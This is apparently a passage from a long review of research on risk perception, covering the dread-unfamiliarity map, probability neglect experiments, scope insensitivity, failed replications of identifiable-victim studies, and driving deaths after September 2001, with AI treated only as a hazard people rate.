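A preregistered replication of the 1978 study doesn't resolve this because it addressed a different question. Its main hypothesis was that perceived risk and benefit are inversely related. Chambers (2022) accepted the plan in advance in *Understanding the relationship between the perception of risks and benefits*. The researchers chose 14 of the original 30 items, added four about the pandemic, and aimed for 1,000 participants. *Revisiting and updating the risk-benefit link* (Frank, 2022) reports a correlation of −0.46 between individuals' risk and benefit ratings for the pandemic items, and −0.62 for COVID-19 vaccines alone. Fox-Glassman and Weber had found no such relation across their 30 hazards.

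The replication team's explanation for that earlier failure also applies to the map. In Peer Community in Registered Reports' *Reply to decision letter reviews*, the team points out that an analysis of averages has only as many data points as there are hazards, so recruiting more people doesn't add any. The choice of hazards therefore matters a great deal. Fox-Glassman, who reviewed the team's plan, noted that quite a few of the chosen hazards came from the unfamiliar but undreaded corner of the map.

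Fox-Glassman and Weber concede that averages hide variation and probably exaggerate how consistent any one person is, but they reply that a broad view of many hazards is still worth having. This seems right, because the method was meant to explain why the public as a whole reacts differently to different hazards. A government that wants to build a nuclear power station will meet something like the average reaction, but a doctor talking to one nervous patient won't. Averages can also hide opposing camps. The mild dread rating for vaccinations (2.57), for example, could come from a calm majority and a terrified few.

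*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) found that people who dreaded a hazard more also thought it riskier, for all seven digital hazards in the study. This finding came from comparing people's ratings of the same hazard, so the link between dread and perceived risk is not purely a product of averaging ratings across people. Unfamiliarity was only weakly related to perceived risk, and for some hazards not reliably so.

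### Where AI lands

This study is one of the few to rate AI on both dread and unfamiliarity. In April 2025, 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, rated seven hazards: generative AI, malware, phishing, identity theft, credential theft, sharing information on social media, and browsing the internet. Only AI fell in the quadrant for high dread and high unfamiliarity. Most of the others were dreaded but familiar. Yet participants rated AI and browsing as the least risky of the seven, and dread was only moderate for all of them.

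The low risk rating is probably partly due to how the questionnaire described the hazards. It defined identity theft and phishing as crimes and malware as something "capable of causing damage", but generative AI as software that produces text, images and videos, with ChatGPT as an example. Participants were comparing a tool with several kinds of attack. If they had rated criminals using AI to impersonate relatives, or AI systems escaping human control, both the risk and the dread ratings might have been much higher. The result is weak evidence about how people see the catastrophic risks of advanced AI.

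Carbone and colleagues also sorted participants into four groups by their ratings. One group found digital hazards serious but understandable, one was relatively unconcerned, one was both alarmed and uncertain, and one was moderately worried but did the least to protect itself. IT workers were more common in the two groups that found the hazards familiar. But AI was the least familiar hazard in every group, so general technical knowledge did not make it seem well understood. The groups are only rough, because they overlap heavily. They averaged 0.10 on a standard measure of how distinct such groups are, which has a maximum of 1.

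Little is known about which uses of AI people dread most, because most research on AI risk perception uses scales that don't measure dread. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) draws on the psychometric tradition but focuses on expected risks, benefits and overall value. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares the public with academic AI experts on the same three judgments. If the two groups differ on overall risk, the gap could come from dread, different estimates of probability, or different views of what AI is good for. Only separate ratings of each could tell these explanations apart. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025), which covers AI built for particular tasks, finds that familiarity, trust and privacy all matter to how risky people think such systems are.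 It also finds little systematic research on how these perceptions form.

People may not distinguish much between AI's dangers. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies how people reason, surveyed people on 16 concerns about AI, including job losses and plagiarism. It found one dominant factor in the answers, meaning that someone very worried about one concern was usually worried about the others. This is compatible with a two-dimensional map of hazards, which describes differences between hazards rather than between people. But it suggests that a general attitude to AI may account for much of what people say about any particular use.

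If AI worries people mainly because it is new, the worry should fade as they get used to it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center tested a related idea and found that Americans' views of AI scientists, which were more negative than their views of climate scientists, did not significantly improve between 2024 and 2025, even as AI became more common in everyday life. But that is only a year, and the finding is about opinions of scientists rather than dread of a technology. Over a longer period, from 1978 to 2013, nuclear power went from one of the least familiar of the 30 hazards on the list to somewhere near the middle, and people still rated it higher on dread than any of the others.

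## Probability neglect: the experiments and how well they hold up

Testing whether people neglect probability requires experiments that change the probability of a harm while keeping the harm itself the same. Ratings of dread aren't enough, because a person can dread nuclear power more than any other hazard and still worry less about it after learning that accidents are extremely rare. In these experiments, probability usually matters less when an outcome arouses strong feeling, but in few of them does it not matter at all. One study from the most famous paper in the field failed to replicate when other researchers repeated it on a large scale.

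### Overweighting, flattening and complete neglect

Discussions of probability neglect often mix up three claims. Overweighting means that people give a small probability more weight than they should, so that a 1% chance of a loss matters more than a hundredth as much as the certain loss. Flattening means that people respond less to differences in probability when the outcome is affect-rich, meaning that it arouses strong feeling, as an electric shock does more than a small fine. Complete neglect means that people respond only to the outcome, so that any chance of it seems as bad as any other. Sunstein uses "probability neglect" broadly enough to cover all three. He applies it to people who treat a 1% chance as nearly equivalent to a 99% chance and to people who merely pay too little attention to the odds, and one of the epigraphs to his essay is about overweighting.

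A probability weighting function makes the differences exact. It is a curve showing how much weight a stated probability gets in a person's choices. The economist Drazen Prelec proposed this formula for it:

w(p) = exp[−β(−ln p)^α]

Here p is the stated probability and w(p) is its weight. β raises or lowers the whole curve, and α controls how strongly the weight responds to the probability. If both equal 1, the weight equals the probability. If β stays at 1 and α falls below 1, probabilities below about 37% get too much weight, those above it get too little, and the middle of the curve becomes flatter.

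| α (with β = 1) | Weight of a 1% chance | Weight of a 99% chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 99 |
| 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 14 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 4 |
| Close to 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1 |

Complete neglect is therefore the limiting case, in which the weighting curve is flat. Overweighting small chances is not, by itself, evidence of complete neglect. At an α of 0.65, a 1% chance gets almost seven times the weight it should, but a 99% chance still gets fourteen times as much weight as a 1% chance. Even this moderate curve, though, greatly shrinks the differences between remote hazards. If the imaginary town's gas tank went from a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking each year to a 1 in 100 chance, the weight would rise only from 0.015 to 0.067, so a risk a hundred times as large would count for less than five times as much.

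Prospect theory, the best-known psychological theory of risky choice, already includes overweighting. But flattening contradicts the theory's assumption that the weight of a probability doesn't depend on how the outcome feels. Under that assumption, a 1% chance of a fine gets the same weight as a 1% chance of a shock.

Probability neglect also differs from the availability heuristic. A vivid picture of a gas leak might make a leak seem more likely, as that heuristic predicts, or it might lead people to disregard how likely one is. Sunstein admits that the two are often hard to tell apart in practice. Experimenters try to separate them by telling participants the probability, but this works only if participants believe the number.

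### Kisses, coupons and shocks

The evidence for flattening begins with Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), which argued that the weighting curve gets its shape partly from people's feelings about outcomes. Going from no chance to a slight chance of something exciting or frightening makes a big difference, because it gives people something to hope for or dread. Further increases add little until the outcome becomes nearly certain. The curve should therefore be flatter in the middle for affect-rich outcomes than for money.

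In their first study, 40 people imagined choosing between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When both prizes were certain, 35% chose the kiss, but when each had a 1% chance, 70% did. If people used the same weighting curve for both prizes, cutting both chances to 1% shouldn't have changed anyone's choice. A second study found a similar reversal between a coupon for tuition fees and one for a European holiday, with the holiday more attractive when winning was unlikely.

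In the third study, participants imagined an experiment with some chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock", or of a $20 penalty, and stated the most they would pay to avoid taking part. Each person considered only one probability. The median payments were as follows.

| Outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

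People would pay a dollar to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, when the expected loss is only 20 cents. This shows some overweighting of the small probability, though a dollar may just be the smallest sum they thought worth naming. The payments to avoid the shock show almost complete neglect of probability. If people pay in proportion to the weights in Prelec's formula, with β at 1, the money payments imply an α of about 0.70 and the shock payments an α of about 0.06.

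People would pay seven times as much to avoid an unlikely shock as to avoid an unlikely penalty, but little more than half as much to avoid a nearly certain shock as a nearly certain penalty, so strong feeling didn't simply make them overreact. If fear works like this outside the laboratory, people will do too much about unlikely dangers and may do too little about likely ones.

One weakness of this comparison is that the penalty has a stated dollar value and the shock does not. A sensible participant would pay at most $20 to avoid the penalty, but each participant had to come up with a value for the shock. The difficulty of doing that could partly explain why the amounts they offered to avoid the shock varied so little with its probability.

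Studies of bodily arousal avoid this difficulty because participants don't have to name a price. Sunstein describes experiments in which people waited through a countdown for a shock. Their physiological reactions varied with the shock's stated strength but not with its stated probability. In one 1975 study, heart rates were about the same whether the chance of a shock was 50% or 100%. These results fit the worry ratings for risky investments that Loewenstein and his co-authors cite. But the shock experiments show only that arousal can be insensitive to probability, and people may still take probability into account when they choose.

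### What Many Labs 2 repeated

The film-star result did not replicate in a much larger study. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated 28 published findings with samples from many countries, and tested this one with 7,218 participants. When the prizes were unlikely, 47% chose the kiss, compared with 51% when the prizes were certain. The standardised difference was −0.08 (95% confidence interval −0.13 to −0.03), against 0.74 in the original. This effect was small, in the opposite direction, and detectable only because the sample was so large.

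The original result was never strong evidence. Its figures correspond to 14 people out of 20 choosing the kiss in one condition and 7 out of 20 in the other, and its confidence interval ran from just above zero to 1.74. A defender of the theory could say that a kiss from a film star doesn't arouse strong feeling in everyone, but that would need separate evidence. If researchers could relabel an outcome as affect-poor whenever a prediction failed, the theory would be hard to test.

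The replication covers only the first of the three studies. It doesn't test overweighting, because someone who overweighted a 1% chance of either prize would make the same choice in both conditions. It also doesn't repeat the shock study, in which participants considered a bad outcome and gave prices instead of making choices. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists Many Labs 2 as the only attempt to repeat any part of the paper, so no direct replication has confirmed or refuted the famous $7 and $10 figures.

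### Arsenic in drinking water

Sunstein tested flattening with a more realistic danger, cancer from arsenic in drinking water. He asked 83 University of Chicago law students for the most they would pay to eliminate a risk of either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000. Half the groups read only that the risk was of cancer, and the others read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful" and ate away at the internal organs. Students ticked one of seven amounts, from $0 to "$800 or more". Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, report a second version, run at Harvard Law School in 2008.

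| Description and risk | Chicago: mean (median) | Harvard: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 ($25) | $59 ($25) |
| Plain, 1 in 100,000 | $194 ($100) | $241 ($100) |
| Vivid, 1 in 1,000,000 | $133 ($100) | $211 ($200) |
| Vivid, 1 in 100,000 | $241 ($100) | $250 ($100) |

At Chicago, the tenfold increase in risk raised the average payment by 173% with the plain description and by 81% with the vivid one. Sunstein calls this "highly suggestive" but acknowledges that the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. The difference is small in dollars, since the larger risk added $123 to the average with the plain description and $108 with the vivid one. The percentages differ mainly because the vivid description had already raised what people would pay to remove the smaller risk.

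The answer scale also made flattening more likely. The top box was $800, so a student who would pay $100 to remove the smaller risk and $1,000 to remove the larger one could not say so. This limit mattered most for the vivid description, which pushed answers upwards. The groups were also small. The published averages imply 20 and 18 students for the plain description and 22 and 23 for the vivid one.

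The Harvard results look much more like neglect. The larger risk raised the average payment by $182 with the plain description but only $39 with the vivid one, and the median payment in the vivid condition was lower for the larger risk. But these groups were even smaller, with 19 and 15 students for the lower risk and as few as 13 for the higher. In a group of 15, one student who ticks $800 instead of $0 raises the average by $53. Sunstein and Zeckhauser also give the Chicago medians for the vivid description as $100 and $200, while Sunstein's original table has $100 for both. Their Chicago medians are identical to the Harvard ones, so this is probably a copying error.

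Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, state the conclusion more strongly. They report that payments to remove a vividly described arsenic risk did not change when the risk was ten times as likely, and that people demanded the same price to accept an electric shock whether its chance was 1% or 100%. The shock result comes closest in this literature to complete neglect, but the experiment had no comparison group facing a loss of money, so it can't show how much of the insensitivity was due to the shock.

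People are often insensitive to small probabilities even when the subject is dull. Sunstein cites a study by Kunreuther and co-workers in which people would pay about the same for insurance against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000,000. Each person saw only one of these numbers, and few people can judge how large a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 is without another risk to compare it with. Comparing risks side by side helps only partly. In a study of serious road injuries, people would pay only 20% more for a risk reduction three times as large (12 in 100,000 rather than 4 in 100,000).

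In insurance experiments, people tend either to treat a remote hazard as no risk or to pay far more than the expected loss to cover it. Neither group distinguishes finely between probabilities, but only the people who overpay are overreacting. The arsenic experiments add a little evidence that vivid description makes people even less sensitive to probability. Settling the question would take an experiment with several hundred participants and an open-ended answer scale.

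### Choosing between side effects

Later researchers asked whether people facing an upsetting outcome give its probability a distorted weight or ignore the probability and compare only the outcomes. *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014) tested these possibilities by giving each person the same problems twice, once with medical side effects and once with money.

Suppose a participant would pay 20 Swiss francs to avoid a fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. She then chooses between a drug with a 15% chance of fever and one with a 10% chance of insomnia. Multiplying each amount by its probability gives 3 francs for the fever and 2.50 for the insomnia, so a person who follows expected value takes the drug that may cause insomnia. A person who looks only at the worst outcome of each drug takes the one that may cause fever, because fever is less bad. This rule, called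 minimax, ignores probability completely. Later the participant faces the same choice with losses of 20 and 25 francs in place of the side effects.

In the first study, with 40 students, people reversed their choice from one version to the other 46% of the time. That is close to the 50% expected from random choice, so the reversals alone are weak evidence. The better evidence comes from classifying people by the rule that best fitted their choices. The second study used hotel amenities as pleasant outcomes, and the rule that ignored probability was to choose the option with the best amenity, whatever its chance.

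| Outcomes (number of people) | Expected value: money | Expected value: affect-rich | Ignores probability: money | Ignores probability: affect-rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects (40) | 60% | 30% | 5% | 45% |
| Hotel amenities (80) | 94% | 59% | 4% | 39% |
| Side effects (96) | 73% | 20% | 21% | 76% |

In the third study, the probabilities and outcomes were hidden behind boxes on a screen, and participants clicked to see them. In the money problems, they opened both kinds of box about equally often, 5.5 times per problem for probabilities and 5.6 for outcomes. In the side-effect problems, they opened probabilities 4.0 times and outcomes 4.5 times. This supports the idea that feeling draws attention away from probability, but the shift is small. The share of clicks on probabilities fell from about 50% to 47%, which is hard to reconcile with three-quarters of the participants ignoring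 them.

The classification may exaggerate neglect because its only alternative to minimax was exact multiplication. Someone who gave probabilities a distorted weight might therefore have been classified as using minimax. To address this, Pachur and colleagues also fitted prospect theory, which has an adjustable weighting curve, to all participants' choices combined. It fit the choices about money clearly better than minimax did, but the two were almost tied for side effects.

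The two tied because prospect theory's fitted curve was almost flat, so it made much the same predictions as a rule that ignores probability. The researchers used a different formula from Prelec's, but it also includes a measure of sensitivity to probability, and the best estimate of that sensitivity was 0.001 in both studies of side effects. For the hotel amenities, sensitivity was about the same as for money (0.62 against 0.60). Together with the failure of the film-star study, this suggests that flattening may be weaker or less consistent for pleasant outcomes than for unpleasant ones.

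Combining everyone's choices can produce a curve that describes nobody. Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, avoided this by giving 82 students 44 problems of each kind, enough to fit a separate curve to each person. Average sensitivity fell from 0.49 for money to about 0.35 for side effects, still well above zero. The curve was also higher for side effects, so overweighting and flattening occurred together. The average estimates for participants who saw only the names of the side effects imply that a 1% chance of losing money had a weight of about 0.15, while a 1% chance of a side effect had a weight of 0.54. A 99% chance had a weight of about 0.95 in both cases.

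Prospect theory best described 95% of these participants when the choices involved money, but 29% when they involved side effects. For side effects, minimax best described 31%, and neither model did better than random guessing for the other 40%. Suter and colleagues conclude that strong feeling leads some people, but not all, to adopt a simple rule that neglects probability. Even the 31% may be too high. The comparison penalised prospect theory because it has four adjustable numbers and minimax has one, so a person who gave probability a little weight could have been classed as ignoring it. The 40% may have been following some other rule or choosing inconsistently. Suter and colleagues also tried a model that mixes feeling with calculation, but it left just as many people unexplained.

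### Whether people can price a bad smell

All these experiments compare money with something else, and the two differ in more than the feelings they arouse. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, argue that the important difference is that money comes as a number. Anyone can take 15% of 20 francs, but it isn't clear what 15% of a fever would be. If people can't combine the outcome with the probability, they will give the probability less weight, even when they have little feeling about the outcome. In one of their experiments, people who had first put a price on an item were as sensitive to the chance of winning it as they were to the chance of winning money. The items were ordinary consumer goods, so the result shows that insensitivity can arise without strong feeling, but it doesn't rule out a separate effect of feeling.

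Suter and colleagues tested the objection that people merely lack a number by showing half their participants the price they had themselves set for each side effect next to its name. This made no detectable difference to how often they chose the option with the better expected value, or to their sensitivity to probability. The result is a good reply to the objection, but only if the prices reflect how people value the side effects. Someone who said 20 francs because the questionnaire required an answer may not think of a fever as a loss of 20 francs, and seeing the figure again won't change that.

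They also compared outcomes of the same type and found lower sensitivity for more upsetting ones. For money, it fell from 0.42 to 0.23. But the more upsetting losses were also larger, with a median of 200 francs against 15, so the size of the loss could be responsible. Participants also expected to be only slightly more upset by the side effects than by the matching sums of money, with average ratings of 6.3 and 5.7 on a 10-point scale. Such a small difference in feeling is unlikely to explain the whole difference in choices.

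Nobody in the studies above got ill or paid anything, but *Money does not stink* (von Helversen, Coppin and Scheibehenne, 2020) used real smells, including old socks, sweat and faeces. Students sniffed eight smells and stated how much they would pay to avoid smelling each one again for a minute. They then chose between gambles on smells and between matching gambles on money, and the researchers picked one decision at random and carried it out. They tested 60 people but could analyse the choices of only 48, because the other 12 hadn't given enough different prices.

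People chose to risk the worse outcome, which was always the less likely one, in 72% of choices about money and 56% of choices about smells. People who ignored probability completely would never have made that choice, so the result supports flattening and rules out complete neglect for most participants. Random carelessness doesn't explain the lower figure for smells. It would have moved every gamble towards an even split, but people were less willing to risk the worse smell even in gambles where only a minority had risked the larger loss of money.

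The experiment doesn't fully answer the pricing objection. Von Helversen and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it hard to price a smell and that this could have produced the difference. But they point out that the prices closely followed the students' ratings of unpleasantness. Eleven participants lost a gamble on a smell and could either sniff it or pay the price they had named. Seven sniffed and four paid, a fairly even split that suggests the prices were about right.

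Other experiments with real outcomes have produced conflicting results. Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007), in *A shocking experiment*, gave people choices between real electric shocks and found weighting curves similar to those in earlier lottery studies. This seems to count against flattening, but they had no group choosing between sums of money. In the smell experiment, too, the curve for smells was much like the usual curve for money, while the experiment's own money curve was unusually sensitive to probability. Von Helversen and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people who could see and smell fresh cookies were equally willing to gamble for them at high and low odds, while people who had only read about the cookies preferred high odds. A later team failed to replicate this result. In an experiment with vouchers, the less exciting ones differed most from money.

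Pachur and colleagues point out that the remedy depends on the mechanism. If frightened people give a small probability too much weight, the remedy is to draw attention away from it, but if they leave it out of the decision, the remedy is to make it more prominent. Displaying the number may not be enough. Participants in their third study opened the boxes with the probabilities about four times per problem, yet a rule that ignores probability still described most of their choices between side effects better than expected value did.

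## Why fear is often too weak for large, distant or unfamiliar harms

People who react to an upsetting outcome without considering its probability will often be too afraid of unlikely dangers. But if they also don't consider its size, they may not be afraid enough of enormous ones. Psychologists call this second tendency scope insensitivity. People feel or pay about the same even when the number of victims, or the amount at stake, changes greatly. Some evidence supports this, although the best-known experiments, on charity for sick and hungry children, have replicated poorly. Research on how people learn probabilities gives a separate reason to expect too little fear, especially of harms that have never happened.

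### Feeling and calculation

In *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* (2004), Hsee and Rottenstreich distinguish two ways of deciding how much something matters. Someone who values by calculation considers the amount, so twice as much matters roughly twice as much. Someone who values by feeling relies on their emotional reaction, which depends mostly on whether there is any of the thing at all. A gas leak that kills 100 people is horrible to think about, but for a person relying on feeling, one that kills 1,000 is hardly more horrible.

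Slovic (2007), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, expresses this with a formula from research on the senses. The strength of a sensation is roughly the strength of the stimulus raised to some power β, usually less than 1. In some studies of brightness β is 0.5, so a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright. Applied to deaths, the formula gives the following amounts of concern, with one death counting as 1.

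| β | 1 death | 1,000 deaths | 1,000,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (calculation) | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 (a pure step) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Slovic describes two defensible ways of valuing lives. One counts every life equally. The other gives very large losses extra weight per life because they threaten the survival of a whole community. A β below 1 is too low on both views.

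Insensitivity to size and insensitivity to probability can offset each other. The tank and the road junction in the imaginary town have the same expected harm. On the moderate weighting curve from the previous section (an α of 0.65), the tank's 1 in 10,000 chance gets a weight of 0.0145 and the junction's 1 in 10 chance gets 0.18. If β is 0.5, the tank's thousand deaths count as 32, which multiplied by the weight gives 0.46, well above the junction's 0.18. If β is 0.3, the tank's result is only 0.12, and people would worry more about the junction. These values are only illustrative, but they show that the two tendencies alone don't determine whether people will fear a remote catastrophe too much or too little.

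The direct evidence for valuation by feeling is thin. One of Hsee and Rottenstreich's experiments compared music books, which arouse some feeling, with cash. As they predicted, the monetary value of the reward mattered less when the reward was books, but the difference explained only about 2% of the variation in people's answers. FORRT's *Music, Pandas, and Muggers*, an entry in the same atlas of replications, lists one later attempt, by Feldman and Tam in 2021, and classes its outcome as mixed. For the music books, Feldman and Tam found the same pattern at about half the size (1%, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.3% to 3%). The effect therefore seems to be real, but an effect this small gives little support for anything as stark as a step. Cash is also easier to scale than books, and the same objection applies to the experiments with shocks and side effects.

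Slovic and his co-workers asked students how strongly they would support new airport safety equipment. Students who read that it would save 98% of 150 lives at risk supported it more than students who read that it would save 150 lives. Even saving 85% of the 150 got more support. Slovic's explanation is that saving 98% feels very good because it is close to the maximum, while saving 150 lives feels only vaguely good. But the students may instead have lacked a standard for judging 150 lives, since few people know how many lives safety equipment usually saves. A percentage is easier to judge because it shows what share of the lives at risk would be saved.

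In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) asked people how many lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve a fixed grant of $10 million. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. Slovic infers that saving 9,000 lives in the smaller group seemed more valuable than saving ten times as many in the larger one. A less troubling interpretation is that people expect more from a treatment for a common disease, so they require it to save more lives before it gets funding.

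The same paper reported that people would rather save 4,500 lives out of 11,000 than 4,500 out of 250,000. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization*, tried to repeat two of its studies. According to FORRT's entry on the 1997 paper, three attempts at the first study produced the opposite of the original result, and the overall outcome was again mixed. This evidence is too mixed to assume that each life seems to matter less when more lives are at risk.

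### Whether compassion fades

People who write about mass death often rely on research that measures compassion, which bears on fear only indirectly. One claim from this research, called the identifiable victim effect, is that people are more willing to help a specific, identified person than unidentified or statistical victims. Charities have long built their appeals this way, around a single named child. The other claim is compassion fade, which *Compassion Fade* (2014) defines as a decline in both feeling and helping as the number of people in need goes up.

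Small, Loewenstein and Slovic let people who had just earned money in another study give up to $5 of it to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, some read figures about millions of hungry people in four African countries, and some read both. Those who read only about Rokia gave far more than those who read only the figures. People who read both gave $1.43 on average, not reliably more than the $1.14 from those who read only the figures. Kogut and Ritov found that people donated more to one sick child than to a group of eight who needed the same total sum.

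Neither result has held up well. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* lists one replication of the Rokia experiment, by Maier and co-workers. In that replication, identifying the victim explained none of the variation in donations (partial η² = 0.000, 95% confidence interval up to 0.003). When researchers put a hypothetical version of Kogut and Ritov's choice to 1,835 Americans, a single identified child had no advantage over a group of eight. In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 estimates of the identifiable victim effect and found a correlation of 0.05, which fell to 0.002 after Maier's team adjusted for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

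Two studies in *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) also found no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many. In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024), pictures and descriptions of a child repeatedly changed people's emotions without making them willing to donate more, so arousing emotion evidently doesn't always change behaviour.

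*Helping one or helping many* (2019), a meta-analysis of 95 samples with 13,259 people, gives more support to compassion fade. It found that larger groups of victims received less help. But group size had no significant effect on empathic concern, so compassion fade, if it is real, may not be a failure of sympathy. People facing a larger group instead expected less pleasure from giving and thought their gift would achieve less. The second belief may be sensible, since $5 does more for one child than for each of eight who share it.

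The failed replications are evidence against a special response to single victims, but not against scope insensitivity. The Americans were willing to give about $3 on average whether one child's life was in danger or eight children's were. The questionnaire limited them to $5, and about 36% chose the maximum in one condition, so some might have given more to the group if they could, but nothing suggests that they cared close to eight times as much.

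Comparison can make people more sensitive to numbers. When Kogut and Ritov asked people to choose between one of the eight children and the other seven, 69% chose the seven. Similarly, Small (2010) found that people sympathised more with victims of a loss than with people who had always been badly off, which may be why earthquakes attract more donations than malaria. That difference in sympathy disappeared when people compared the two groups directly. *Affect as an Ordinal System of Utility Assessment* attributes this to feelings being better at ranking things than at measuring how far apart they are. Someone may feel that a thousand deaths are worse than a hundred without feeling how much worse.

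### Rare events and personal experience

Scope insensitivity alone doesn't explain indifference. As Slovic points out, a response that flattens as deaths increase should still be strong for the first few, yet people often live beside serious dangers without fear. Part of the reason is how they learned about the danger. Participants in most experiments on probability neglect read the odds, but in daily life people often have to learn them from what happens around them.

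Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev compared these two ways of learning in 2004. Some participants read a description of each gamble, with its outcomes and probabilities. Others pressed buttons on a computer, saw one outcome per press, and stopped sampling when they felt ready to choose. People who read descriptions tended to choose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, while people who sampled chose as if rare outcomes were less likely. Researchers call this the description–experience gap.

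Small samples explain much of it. Suppose an outcome has a 1% chance on each draw and a person draws 20 times. The chance of never seeing it is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 82%. Most people who sample this way don't know the outcome exists, so they can't give it any weight. Another 17% or so see it exactly once and, if they go by their sample, will put its probability at 5%, five times too high. The average estimate across everyone is correct, but only because a minority's overestimates offset the estimates of the large majority who see no danger.

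Over fifty years in the imaginary town, the chance of at least one fatal crash at the junction is 99.5%, and so is the chance that the tank never leaks. Residents who had lived there that long and judged by experience would conclude that only the junction kills people. They would learn more by counting leaks at similar tanks elsewhere, but a harm with no precedent, such as a catastrophe caused by AI that kills millions of people, has no such cases to count.

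### Climate change, genocide and hurricanes

Elke Weber, who helped develop the risk-as-feelings hypothesis and worked on the button experiment, applied ideas from both to climate change in 2006. She argued that worry moves people to protect themselves and that statistical descriptions of a warming planet arouse little of it. Few people had then suffered harm they could recognise as an effect of climate change, and the worst effects lay decades ahead or in other countries. She added that people can only worry so much, so concern about one hazard may reduce concern about another. She also argued that those who do act often take a single step and then stop.

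Her argument explains how someone can accept the science and remain calm. It is harder to show that a lack of experience was the main cause of inaction, because cutting emissions would be expensive, politically divisive and beyond the power of any one person even if everyone were frightened.

Slovic's explanation of public indifference to genocide has a similar weakness. He argues that feeling depends on attention and mental images, and that large numbers of deaths produce neither. In 2004, while hundreds of thousands of people were dying in Darfur, the nightly news programs on the American networks ABC, NBC and CBS covered it for 18, five and three minutes respectively over the whole year. Viewers who saw so little coverage would struggle to picture the victims. But governments that knew about atrocities in detail also failed to act, and strategic interests could explain their inaction without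 psychology.

People underreact even to hurricanes, which are familiar and easy to picture. Sunstein gives three reasons in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (The New Republic, 2012), written after Hurricane Sandy. Some people believe they are personally immune to serious risks. Some remember earlier warnings that came to nothing and, through the availability heuristic, treat them as evidence of safety. Others dismiss the worst case because they hate thinking about it. Complacency can also spread among friends or neighbours. Sunstein recommends reminding people of cases in which things did go wrong and focusing their attention on the worst outcome.

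That remedy is least useful for unprecedented harms, because nobody can point to an earlier case. A communicator can only describe what might happen, and a vivid description brings back the problem of probability neglect.

### How one person makes both errors

Someone can fear the same hazard too little and then too much. A resident who has lived near the tank for decades without incident probably gives it no thought. After hearing the safety officer's vivid description of a leak, she may be more frightened than a 1 in 10,000 chance warrants. She had been relying on her own experience, which included no leaks, and now she can picture one clearly.

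This would help explain why, in the insurance experiments, people tended either to ignore a remote hazard or to pay far too much for cover. It also suggests that a better description can stop people ignoring a hazard without making their fear proportionate to it. If the officer had described a leak that would kill 20 people instead of 1,000, the resident might have been almost as frightened. To test this properly, researchers would have to measure the same people's fear before and after they read about a hazard, varying both its probability and its death toll.

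## What misdirected fear has cost outside the laboratory

After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, many Americans stopped flying, and more of them than usual died on the roads over the next year. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors, electricity became more expensive, and more people died in cold weather. Researchers have estimated the deaths in both cases and blamed them on an overreaction to a frightening event. The extra deaths are fairly well established, though their number is uncertain. It is less clear how many resulted from fear, and whether that fear ignored probability.

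### Driving after September 2001

Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, argued that Americans avoided flying after the attacks, that some drove instead, and that the extra driving killed people. Air passenger miles in October, November and December 2001 were 20%, 17% and 12% lower than a year earlier. But nobody records why a traveller takes the car, so Gigerenzer looked for signs of the switch in traffic statistics. He expected driving to grow faster than usual, especially on rural interstate highways, which carry much of the country's long-distance traffic.

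| Period | Growth in miles driven on the year before, all roads | Rural interstates |
|---|---|---|
| January–August 2001 | 0.9% | 1% |
| October–December 2001 | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| January–March 2002 | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| April–September 2002 | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| October 2002–March 2003 | 0.5% | −0.2% |

The first months after the attacks fit Gigerenzer's account well, but the later ones don't. From April 2002, traffic grew more slowly on rural interstates than on roads in general. Each figure compares traffic with the same months a year earlier, so the last row's growth of 0.5%, on top of the previous winter's 3%, means that people were driving slightly more than they had just after the attacks, although Gigerenzer takes it to mean that driving had returned to normal. Fatal crashes did return to normal at that point, which is odd if extra driving had caused the earlier increase in them.

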